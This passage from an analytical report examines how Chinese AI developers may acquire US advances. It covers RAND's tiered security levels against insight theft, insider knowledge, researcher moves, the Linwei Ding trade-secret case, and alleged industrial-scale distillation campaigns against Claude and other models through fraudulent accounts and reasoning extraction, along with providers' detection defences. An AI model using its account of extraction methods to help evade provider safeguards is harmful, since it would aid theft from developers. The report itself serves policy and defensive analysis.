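The study lists 44 ways of stealing insights, 38 of which RAND had identified in an earlier report on model weights. The six new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, exploiting former employees' knowledge and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts RAND consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who reveal information by accident. They thought even an amateur could take advantage of former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems.

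Stolen insights take more work to exploit than stolen weights. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, but needs compute, data and skilled engineers to use a training method. However, the method can improve every later model the thief trains. A well-funded Chinese laboratory could gain a lot from a stolen insight that a criminal gang could only sell.

### What stronger protection costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. Every level includes the measures from the levels below it.

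| Level | Attacker it is designed to stop | Attacker's maximum budget | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur working for several days | $1,000 | Monitoring of important devices and networks |
| 2 | A professional hacker working for several weeks | $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need the research, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for several months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments for sensitive research, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
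| 4 | A state operation with 100 people over a year | $10 million | Isolated networks, travel rules, no AI coding assistants that run on outside servers |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with 1,000 people over several years | $1 billion | Vetted staff in sealed buildings, no remote work on the insights, housing on site |

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 starts to restrict how people work, and levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory operates. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Suitable buildings and staff vetting can take years to arrange and may require government help.

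The RAND study describes these drawbacks but does not estimate how much they would slow research. Its experts agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive, but disagreed about whether they were worth it. The panel had 20 members, mostly security specialists, so it was better placed to judge the threats than the effect on research.

Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should accept a slowdown, using 10% as an example. He wrote that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its American competitors, but that the country would benefit if every laboratory slowed down. He assumed that China would otherwise steal everything immediately, leaving the United States with no advantage, whereas with the slowdown its advantage would grow at 90% of full speed.

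The choice is less clear if methods already take months to spread. If US methods reach Chinese laboratories after seven months and better security slows US research by 10%, the delay has to grow to at least 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 months, to preserve the same lead in methods. That is a modest requirement if Chinese laboratories depend on copying. But if they find the methods through their own research, the extra security does not slow them, and US laboratories lose 1.2 months of progress every year.

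### How much more an insider knows

Working inside a leading AI company may reveal less than Aschenbrenner's essays suggest. In May 2026, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by Buck and Anders. The essay is written from the viewpoint of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive. He thinks that having all the private information an employee of a company like OpenAI or Anthropic gets would be as useful to him as knowing now what he would otherwise know roughly 2.5 months later.

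The figure is Shlegeris's guess, though it is close to the median view of the company employees he asked. He reached it by considering what an insider learns about safety work, the capabilities of new models, and algorithms and architecture. He found the safety information most valuable, particularly how companies train a model's character and deal with signs that it is pursuing the wrong goals.

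Early knowledge of capabilities used to be worth more. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and Shlegeris says it kept o1 secret for ten months. Competition now pushes companies to release models sooner. An employee also learns mainly about one company and may not see all of its research. Shlegeris hears a good deal from friends in the industry, so an outsider with fewer contacts would gain more from working at an AI company.

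He ranks algorithms and architecture last. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite less compute and worse data, which he takes as a sign that closed developers have few important secrets. He acknowledges in a footnote that distillation may hide a larger gap in methods. He also thinks that no publicly known change in architecture since GPT-1 has mattered for understanding whether AI systems will do what people want.

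There have been a few exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, and OpenAI knew how well RL worked on chains of thought. Buck and Anders report hearing that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors knew this too. If so, even a lab with good access to gossip can misjudge what its rivals know.

The estimate of 2.5 months is about information that helps with AI safety, so it does not measure how long a secret would keep a Chinese developer behind. Knowing how to shrink the key-value cache, for example, would help a safety researcher very little but could save a developer much of its chip budget. The argument from open-weight models applies more directly to China, because most of the leading ones are Chinese. But their developers could be making up for inferior methods with extra effort or distillation.

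Shlegeris thinks another algorithmic secret as important as o1's could appear, but he does not expect such secrets to be a major source of safety-relevant information. He does expect inside information in general to matter more once AI systems greatly speed up AI research. A company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its best models, its employees might gossip less, and much more progress would happen in two months. This would also affect Chinese developers, who have often learned from a US product that a new approach was worth trying.

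### Know-how and the people who have it

A developer may know what a rival has done and still be unable to repeat it, so on this view the most important secret is the engineering know-how that papers leave out. Participants in RAND's workshop counted knowing what does not work as part of an algorithmic insight.

Suppose a laboratory has six possible fixes for an unstable training run, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. Trying them in random order takes seven weeks on average. A recruit who remembers the right one from a previous job cuts that to two weeks, without taking any documents. Many such savings could add up to months.

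One recruit's knowledge has limits, though. Engineers tune settings to particular chips and models, and an employee who worked on data may know little about RL. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that research also relies on teams that have worked together for a long time. Chinese developers now publish some know-how in their technical reports, so it is available without recruiting anyone.

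Most leading Chinese researchers in the United States seem to stay there. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed 100 who worked at US universities or companies in 2019, and found that 87 were still at US institutions. But even a few departures could matter, since one person can know a valuable method. The sample also includes university researchers who had no access to commercial secrets.

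The careers of DeepSeek's researchers suggest that a Chinese laboratory can do well without recruiting many people from abroad. Zegart and Johnston, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on the company's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at a US institution. The second figure overstates how many could have brought back secrets such as OpenAI's training methods, because time at a US university does not imply access to them.

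Some senior people have moved directly, however. Wu Yonghui, a vice president at Google DeepMind, joined ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu, who had worked on agents at OpenAI, later became chief AI scientist at Tencent. Both men could bring years of experience without revealing anything confidential, and neither move is evidence of wrongdoing. Aschenbrenner heard from friends that ByteDance had also emailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs.

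Researchers often move between US laboratories, which makes it harder for a company to keep its methods to itself. Axios reports that Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher and one of the inventors of the transformer, left for OpenAI in 2026, and that the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that OpenAI engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI, and that OpenAI kept 67% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years.

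Companies sometimes accuse each other of using recruitment to obtain secrets. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. The allegation involves two US companies, but a Chinese recruiter could use the same technique.

Non-compete clauses are one way to slow such transfers. Nolan reports that Google DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months while continuing to pay them. Even six months is longer than the 130 days between o1-preview and R1, so rivals could rediscover a secret technique before the ban ends. The clauses would do less to protect know-how built up over years. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids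 nearly all of them.

### The theft of Google's data-centre secrets

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files described Google's AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom networking card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer.

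According to the indictment quoted in *Situational Awareness*, Ding copied the contents of Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. RAND's level 3, which includes monitoring of staff behaviour and controls on copying, is meant to stop this kind of insider.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 that proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for Chinese conditions. The secrets could have helped a company build a large training cluster, but they did not include methods for training a better language model. The case shows that an insider could get valuable material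 out of Google, but it provides little evidence about how Chinese laboratories learned US training techniques.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Chhabria found too little evidence of this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, but only in late 2023, after the uploads on which the ruling focused. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

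The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low for what Ding had done. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* says Ding is appealing.

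On 19 October, the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Chinese start-up programme) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports the department's claim that MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The government can impose such sanctions without proving its claims at a criminal trial.

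| Claim | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ding stole Google's trade secrets | The jury convicted him and the judge upheld the verdict; Ding is appealing |
| Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government | The jury convicted him but the judge overturned the verdict; the Justice Department is appealing |
| Zhisuan knowingly took part in the theft or benefited from it | The State Department's allegation, on which it based the sanctions |
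| MiraclePlus invested in Zhisuan | The State Department's allegation, which MiraclePlus denies |

China's commerce ministry responded that the country's AI progress came from its own research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. Neither the criminal case nor the sanctions involved DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or the other leading Chinese developers. US companies have accused some of those developers of unauthorised distillation, which requires access to a model's answers but not the help of anyone inside the company.

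## 2026: training on the outputs of US models

During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused Chinese developers of large-scale unauthorised distillation. There is good evidence that this happens, but nobody outside the companies has measured how much it has improved Chinese models.

### Learning from answers and from reasoning

Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for models that recognise images and speech, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). (Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.) In its original form, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher calculates. If $p_T(v)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to token *v* as the next one in a text, and $p_S(v)$ is the student's, training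 reduces

$$-\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The student can learn all three numbers from one example.

Customers of a closed model usually see only the word it picked, not the probabilities it gave to other words. A developer that collects the model's answers can therefore only fine-tune a student model to imitate the text, as it would with text written by people. The student needs more examples than it would if it could also learn from the probabilities. Epoch AI points out that calling this method distillation stretches the original term, though the usage is now common.

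The final answer to a mathematics problem teaches a student model almost nothing about solving the next one, and a finished solution shows only the steps that worked. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, also shows how the US model checked its work and recovered from mistakes. The US developer needed large-scale RL to produce these habits, but the student model can learn many of them through ordinary fine-tuning. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes a post in which Anthropic called such transcripts "the most valuable kind of data" for distillation. Many US developers hide the full traces for this reason.

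*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, describes how developers can also use a rival's strong model to write new practice tasks, remove errors from existing training data, or grade another model's attempts during RL. Grading takes a capable model when the task is too complex for a simple program to check, such as translating a large piece of software into another programming language so that it still works properly.

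### What experiments show about the transfer

The group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that distilled o1 in November 2024 needed very little data. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, it selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. The group used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further and reported good results in mathematics. It also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original research and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

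DeepSeek ran a larger experiment with its own model, R1, as the teacher. It fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, which makes about 4 billion tokens in total.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | MATH (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
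| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 in mathematics with about one-twentieth of R1's 671 billion total parameters. Science scores fell further below R1's, probably because they depend more on stored knowledge, which a smaller model can hold less of. The smallest student kept most of R1's performance on the easier MATH problems but scored nearly two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME.

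Distillation seems particularly useful for small models. Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B reached only 22.3% on AIME after RL. The distilled model of the same size reached 55.5%, but it started from a newer Alibaba model, so the comparison is not exact.

These results also show the limits of the technique. The student model must start from a good base model, which distillation from another company's answers does not provide. It learns mainly the skills the developer asked about. Toner told the Senate that distillation cannot "steal" a whole model and can only speed up or replace certain phases of a developer's training. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

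### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies would have broken its regional restrictions as well as its terms of use.

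MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on coding and the use of software tools. Anthropic said it had noticed this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered agents, coding and computer vision. DeepSeek accounted for about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, but it used some of them to have Claude grade answers for RL. Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies "with high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, observations by other companies.

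OpenAI gave its account of distillation in a letter to the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which Toner cites. CNAS quotes OpenAI's description of a "maturing ecosystem" in China that adapted to new protections. ASIS International reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about distillation from China. Google disclosed a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract reasoning, but did not name the company behind it.

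On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo to federal agencies that "foreign entities, principally based in China" were distilling US models on an industrial scale. He conceded that the resulting models do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). In his view, they can look comparable on selected benchmarks and sell for much less. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

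On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and the Shanghai start-up StepFun. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the US models that each company allegedly used, including Claude Fable 5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 for Z.ai's work on reasoning.

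The agencies wrote that a campaign running since late 2024 had contributed to the training of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and listed Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several versions of GPT-4 among its targets. Only the GPT-4 versions existed when DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so the other models could have influenced only later versions.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's often-quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it left out data obtained through distillation. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Anthropic's Fable. At that price, a dataset the size of the one DeepSeek used for its Qwen students would cost about $200,000, which would barely change the total. The objection is stronger if it refers to what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself,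 but the agencies did not estimate this.

Two days later, Anthropic published much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists by company.

| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February statement | Exchanges in Anthropic's September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | More than 151 million, May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July 2026 |
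| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | More than 3.4 million, June and July 2026 |

The report also accused MiniMax, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic said that Alibaba had turned Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models, and had used Claude to help with research on model architecture and RL. The four totals in the last column add up to about 190 million, more than ten times the February figure, but the periods differ and some of the increase may reflect better detection. Some exchanges may not have been used for training, because Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had also passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and shown those customers Claude's answers.

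None of the six companies in the advisory answered The Next Web's requests for comment (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a US official, they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that by 18 September China was warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

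Chinese researchers have been more willing to discuss the practice. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts." It also mentions an interview in which Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer, appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread.

### How much outsiders have confirmed

The best public evidence comes from more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times published the results in November. In one paper, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In another, from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans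 to train a small model to organise teams of AI agents.

These papers show that Chinese companies train models on the outputs of US ones. They do not confirm the covert campaigns Anthropic described, which involved newer models and far more data. The government documents in the review encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for factories, but did not tell companies to distil American models.

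The September advisory adds the authority of three US agencies, but it is not fully independent of the companies. Anthropic's February statement had already reported that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail the advisory includes. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction.

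Outsiders cannot inspect the records behind Anthropic's counts and attributions. The company competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported export controls on chips. In its February statement, it argued that China's rapid progress does not show the controls are failing, because much of that progress came from US models. Anthropic may well be right about who controlled the accounts, but it presented no measurement of how much the data improved the Chinese models.

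Some independent researchers compared the words and phrases that each model overuses and concluded that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI mentions this work but is unsure how much weight to give it, because it has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's. Text by every well-known model now circulates on the web, so a model can pick up another's habits without anyone intending it.

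Toner thinks there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil US models. The documents and separate reports from several US companies support her view. The exact volumes and the accounts of what each company did with the data are still only the accusers' claims.

### US measures against distillation

In its memo, the White House promised to share intelligence with US developers and look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that would direct the government to identify and punish those responsible. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and export blacklisting "will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Uren (2026) doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese laboratories much (*U.S. Vows to Fight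 Distillation Attacks*).

Existing law complicates some of these measures. Distillation itself is legal, although breaking a provider's terms of use is a breach of contract. The Entity List, the main US export blacklist, restricts the sale of controlled items, but the Commerce Department does not count access to a model over the internet as a controlled item. CNAS therefore proposes that the president use emergency economic powers to bar US companies from serving designated developers, and move to full financial sanctions if the distillation continues. It also wants official guidance that companies can share warning signs without breaking competition or privacy law. Cloud companies that resell models often promise not to show customers' requests to the models' developers, so each company may see only part of a campaign.

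In their September advisory, the agencies suggested that providers secretly give worse answers to accounts they suspect of distillation, so that the companies using those accounts would not know to respond. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would also get worse answers without knowing it. Toner had warned in April that measures against distillation tend to catch legitimate users and could make US companies less competitive.

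Anthropic announced new defences on 12 October 2026 in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*. It restricted how customers can reuse records of Claude's reasoning, trained classifiers to recognise attempts to extract that reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. "Early evidence" suggested that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. Anthropic says the system wrongly blocks legitimate requests less than 0.1% of the time, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company also acknowledged turning away significant revenue.

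KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic made these measurements itself, on its own platform. Distillers may have moved to other US providers. Even a 99% cut could leave a useful amount of data if a campaign was large enough. One per cent of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its Qwen students. But many of those exchanges might lack the reasoning that made R1's examples useful.

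Defences also work well only if they cover every developer's models. CNAS notes that once one Chinese company has learned from a US model and published the weights of its own model, others can freely distil from it. Blocking one company's access may then only delay the others.

### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI estimates, from a few imperfect comparisons, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs by roughly "several-fold". Matching the R1-distilled Qwen models without distillation would take several times more pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and at least hundreds of times more on MATH. This large difference suggested that single benchmarks were a poor guide, so Epoch AI looked for models that had kept a broader range of abilities.

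One comparison was Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so six is an upper limit on the factor by which distillation reduced the tokens needed. OpenAI's "mini" models were another comparison. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. But the mini models do considerably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

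These comparisons measure different savings. Using fewer tokens saves training compute, while a smaller model also costs less to run, and it is hard to work out a developer's total costs from either. Epoch AI expects distillation to narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but not to close it, though it calls its evidence patchy and this conclusion a weak guess.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean in months. Assume that the effective compute behind the best models, counting both chips and better methods, grows by a factor *g* each year. A developer whose effective compute is smaller than the leader's by a constant factor *R* then trails by

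$$L = 12 \times \frac{\log R}{\log g} \text{ months}$$

The table uses an illustrative growth rate of ten times a year and a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Saving from distillation | Remaining disadvantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 12.0 months |
| 2 times | 5 times | 8.4 months |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 6.3 months |
| 5 times | 2 times | 3.6 months |

A threefold saving would nearly halve the lag in this example. The real effect is probably smaller, because the savings Epoch AI found apply to training a model, whereas AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Distillation could still replace some of those experiments if it supplies data that a company would otherwise have to learn how to produce.

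The alleged amounts of data are large enough to matter for some companies. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February statement contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. CNAS compares this with an estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for R1's whole fine-tuning dataset, and argues that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third of Lambert's range is actually about eight to 20 times the size of R1's dataset.

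An equal split is also misleading because MiniMax was responsible for about four-fifths of the exchanges. Its share of Lambert's estimate is at least 120 billion tokens, and he thought that about 100 billion could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek's share, calculated the same way, is only 1.4 billion to 4 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset. Based on the February figures, MiniMax appears to have benefited substantially and DeepSeek modestly. The September totals, if correct, would change this assessment, because DeepSeek's alleged volume in two weeks of July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February.

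Lambert doubts that imitation alone can produce a leading reasoning model. Epoch AI reports his view that a model usually needs large-scale RL to work well in many environments. An imitated trace shows how the teacher model solved a problem, whereas RL makes the student model practise on the problems it still fails, which may differ from the ones the teacher fails. Chinese companies would therefore still have to build training environments and pay for long RL runs.

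But the two methods can support each other. A student that has first learned from good traces will solve more problems during RL, so it has more successes to learn from. US models can also supply the tasks and grades for RL, which Anthropic says some of the accused companies wanted from Claude. Distillation could therefore reduce the cost of RL considerably, without replacing it.

In her testimony, Toner judged that other factors were "at least as important" as distillation to China's progress, including real innovation by Chinese researchers and other ways of obtaining US secrets. Distillation mainly provides training data, while a developer also needs algorithms, chips and skilled staff. Training data can also leak in other ways. In early April, hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies data to leading US laboratories.

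A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, but neither they nor the official quantified its effect.

CNAS, whose position is closer to Washington's, argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not spend so much on distillation if it were not worthwhile. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but a company would also do it for a modest benefit if the data was cheap. CNAS adds that China has few firms that sell expert-written data or RL environments, so its developers may depend on US models for both. These developers could also be producing more of this material themselves, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu described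 doing in their reports.

CNAS explains why the effect of distillation can't be measured precisely. Measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Only the accused company has the base model and the rest of the training data, and two full runs could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but distillation may help a large model much less, or much more, than a small one.

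### Whether a steady lag proves copying

For several years, Chinese models have stayed only months behind US ones, and some people take this as proof of copying. A model trained only to imitate another cannot overtake it, and the training cannot begin until the other model is available. If collecting the data, training the new model and releasing it always took about six months, the new model would always be about six months behind. On this argument, independent researchers with far fewer chips should have fallen steadily further back.

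The last step is wrong because, in the formula above, a developer's lag grows only if its disadvantage in compute grows. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute and a threefold saving from distillation trails by 6.3 months, and so does a company with 30% of the leader's compute and no distillation, so the two cannot be told apart by their lag alone. Epoch AI suspects that the overall gap in compute has changed little, and that this is why the gap in capability has not changed much.

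Chinese progress could also depend on US progress without any distillation, as the quick Chinese response to o1 suggests. US companies have trailed the leading US lab by similar periods. Anthropic, for example, took a year to pass GPT-4, and nobody attributes its catching up to distillation.

The lag has also varied widely, from four to 14 months according to Epoch AI. The longest delay, before a Chinese model matched GPT-4, ended before the campaigns described in the agencies' advisory began. A fixed copying cycle would produce such a wide range only if access to US models or the time needed for training had also changed a great deal.

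Chinese models come closest to US ones in mathematics, science and coding, and do worse on unfamiliar abstract puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI benchmark. Distillation could explain this pattern, because a developer can easily collect thousands of solved programming tasks. But as CNAS acknowledges, a company with limited resources would also concentrate on the skills that customers pay for, which would produce the same pattern.

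A sudden loss of access would be a better test. If US companies made their models much harder to distil while Chinese companies kept the same chips and staff, a longer lag in their next releases would suggest that distillation had been important. Anthropic's restrictions in autumn 2026 come fairly close to this, but the comparison is seriously flawed because the US government announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, only five weeks after Anthropic described its new defences.

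## 2025 to July 2026: measuring how far behind Chinese models are

By mid-July 2026, most published estimates of the capability lag fell between three and eight months. Estimates for DeepSeek's V4-Pro alone covered that whole range, because testers used different tasks and different rules for deciding when one model matches another.

Epoch AI calculated averages from the ECI. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4-Pro in April 2026 and published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* in July. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, compared scores from Arena, the voting website formerly called Chatbot Arena.

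| Source | Comparison | Period or model release | Reported lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models | January 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | V4-Pro and US models, five subject areas | April 2026 | About 8 months |
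| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, overall | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and US models, cyber tasks | June 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber tasks | April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4-Pro and US models, reasoning tests | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
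| Stanford HAI | Top Chinese and US models on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7% of the score |

### Epoch AI's average for Chinese models

Epoch AI leaves the first model from each country out of its US-China series. These were Meta's LLaMA-65B and a seven-billion-parameter model from Baichuan, and probably neither was at the true frontier.

At the end of the series, the lag was longer than the seven-month average. In December 2025 Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had the highest Chinese score, 145.3, and four other Chinese models were within a point of it. None had passed OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and had been available since 16 April. The lag on 31 December was therefore about eight and a half months.

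That result depended on very small differences. Epoch AI re-estimates every score as new test results arrive, even when the models themselves haven't changed. In a later edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 144.6 to 146.5, while o3 rose only to 147.3. That put the two models less than a point apart, which Epoch AI counts as equal. The earliest US model clearly ahead of V3.2 was now GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August, so the lag on 31 December fell to about five months.

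The later scores give a rough estimate for 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 when Moonshot released it on 20 April. K2.6 still scored below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was then about five months.

### The open-weight series

Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an estimated average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months), according to Epoch AI's method note. The estimate includes non-Chinese models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which matched the best closed models for several weeks in 2024, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

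For 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. By its scores, Chinese developers made all the leading open models in that period, so the figure applies to Chinese models. Epoch AI calls the new gap slightly larger than the old one, but the evidence that it grew is weak. Four months lies well within the earlier estimate's confidence interval, and the two estimates were calculated differently, since the earlier one averaged over levels of capability and the 2026 one averaged over days.

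### Converting points into months

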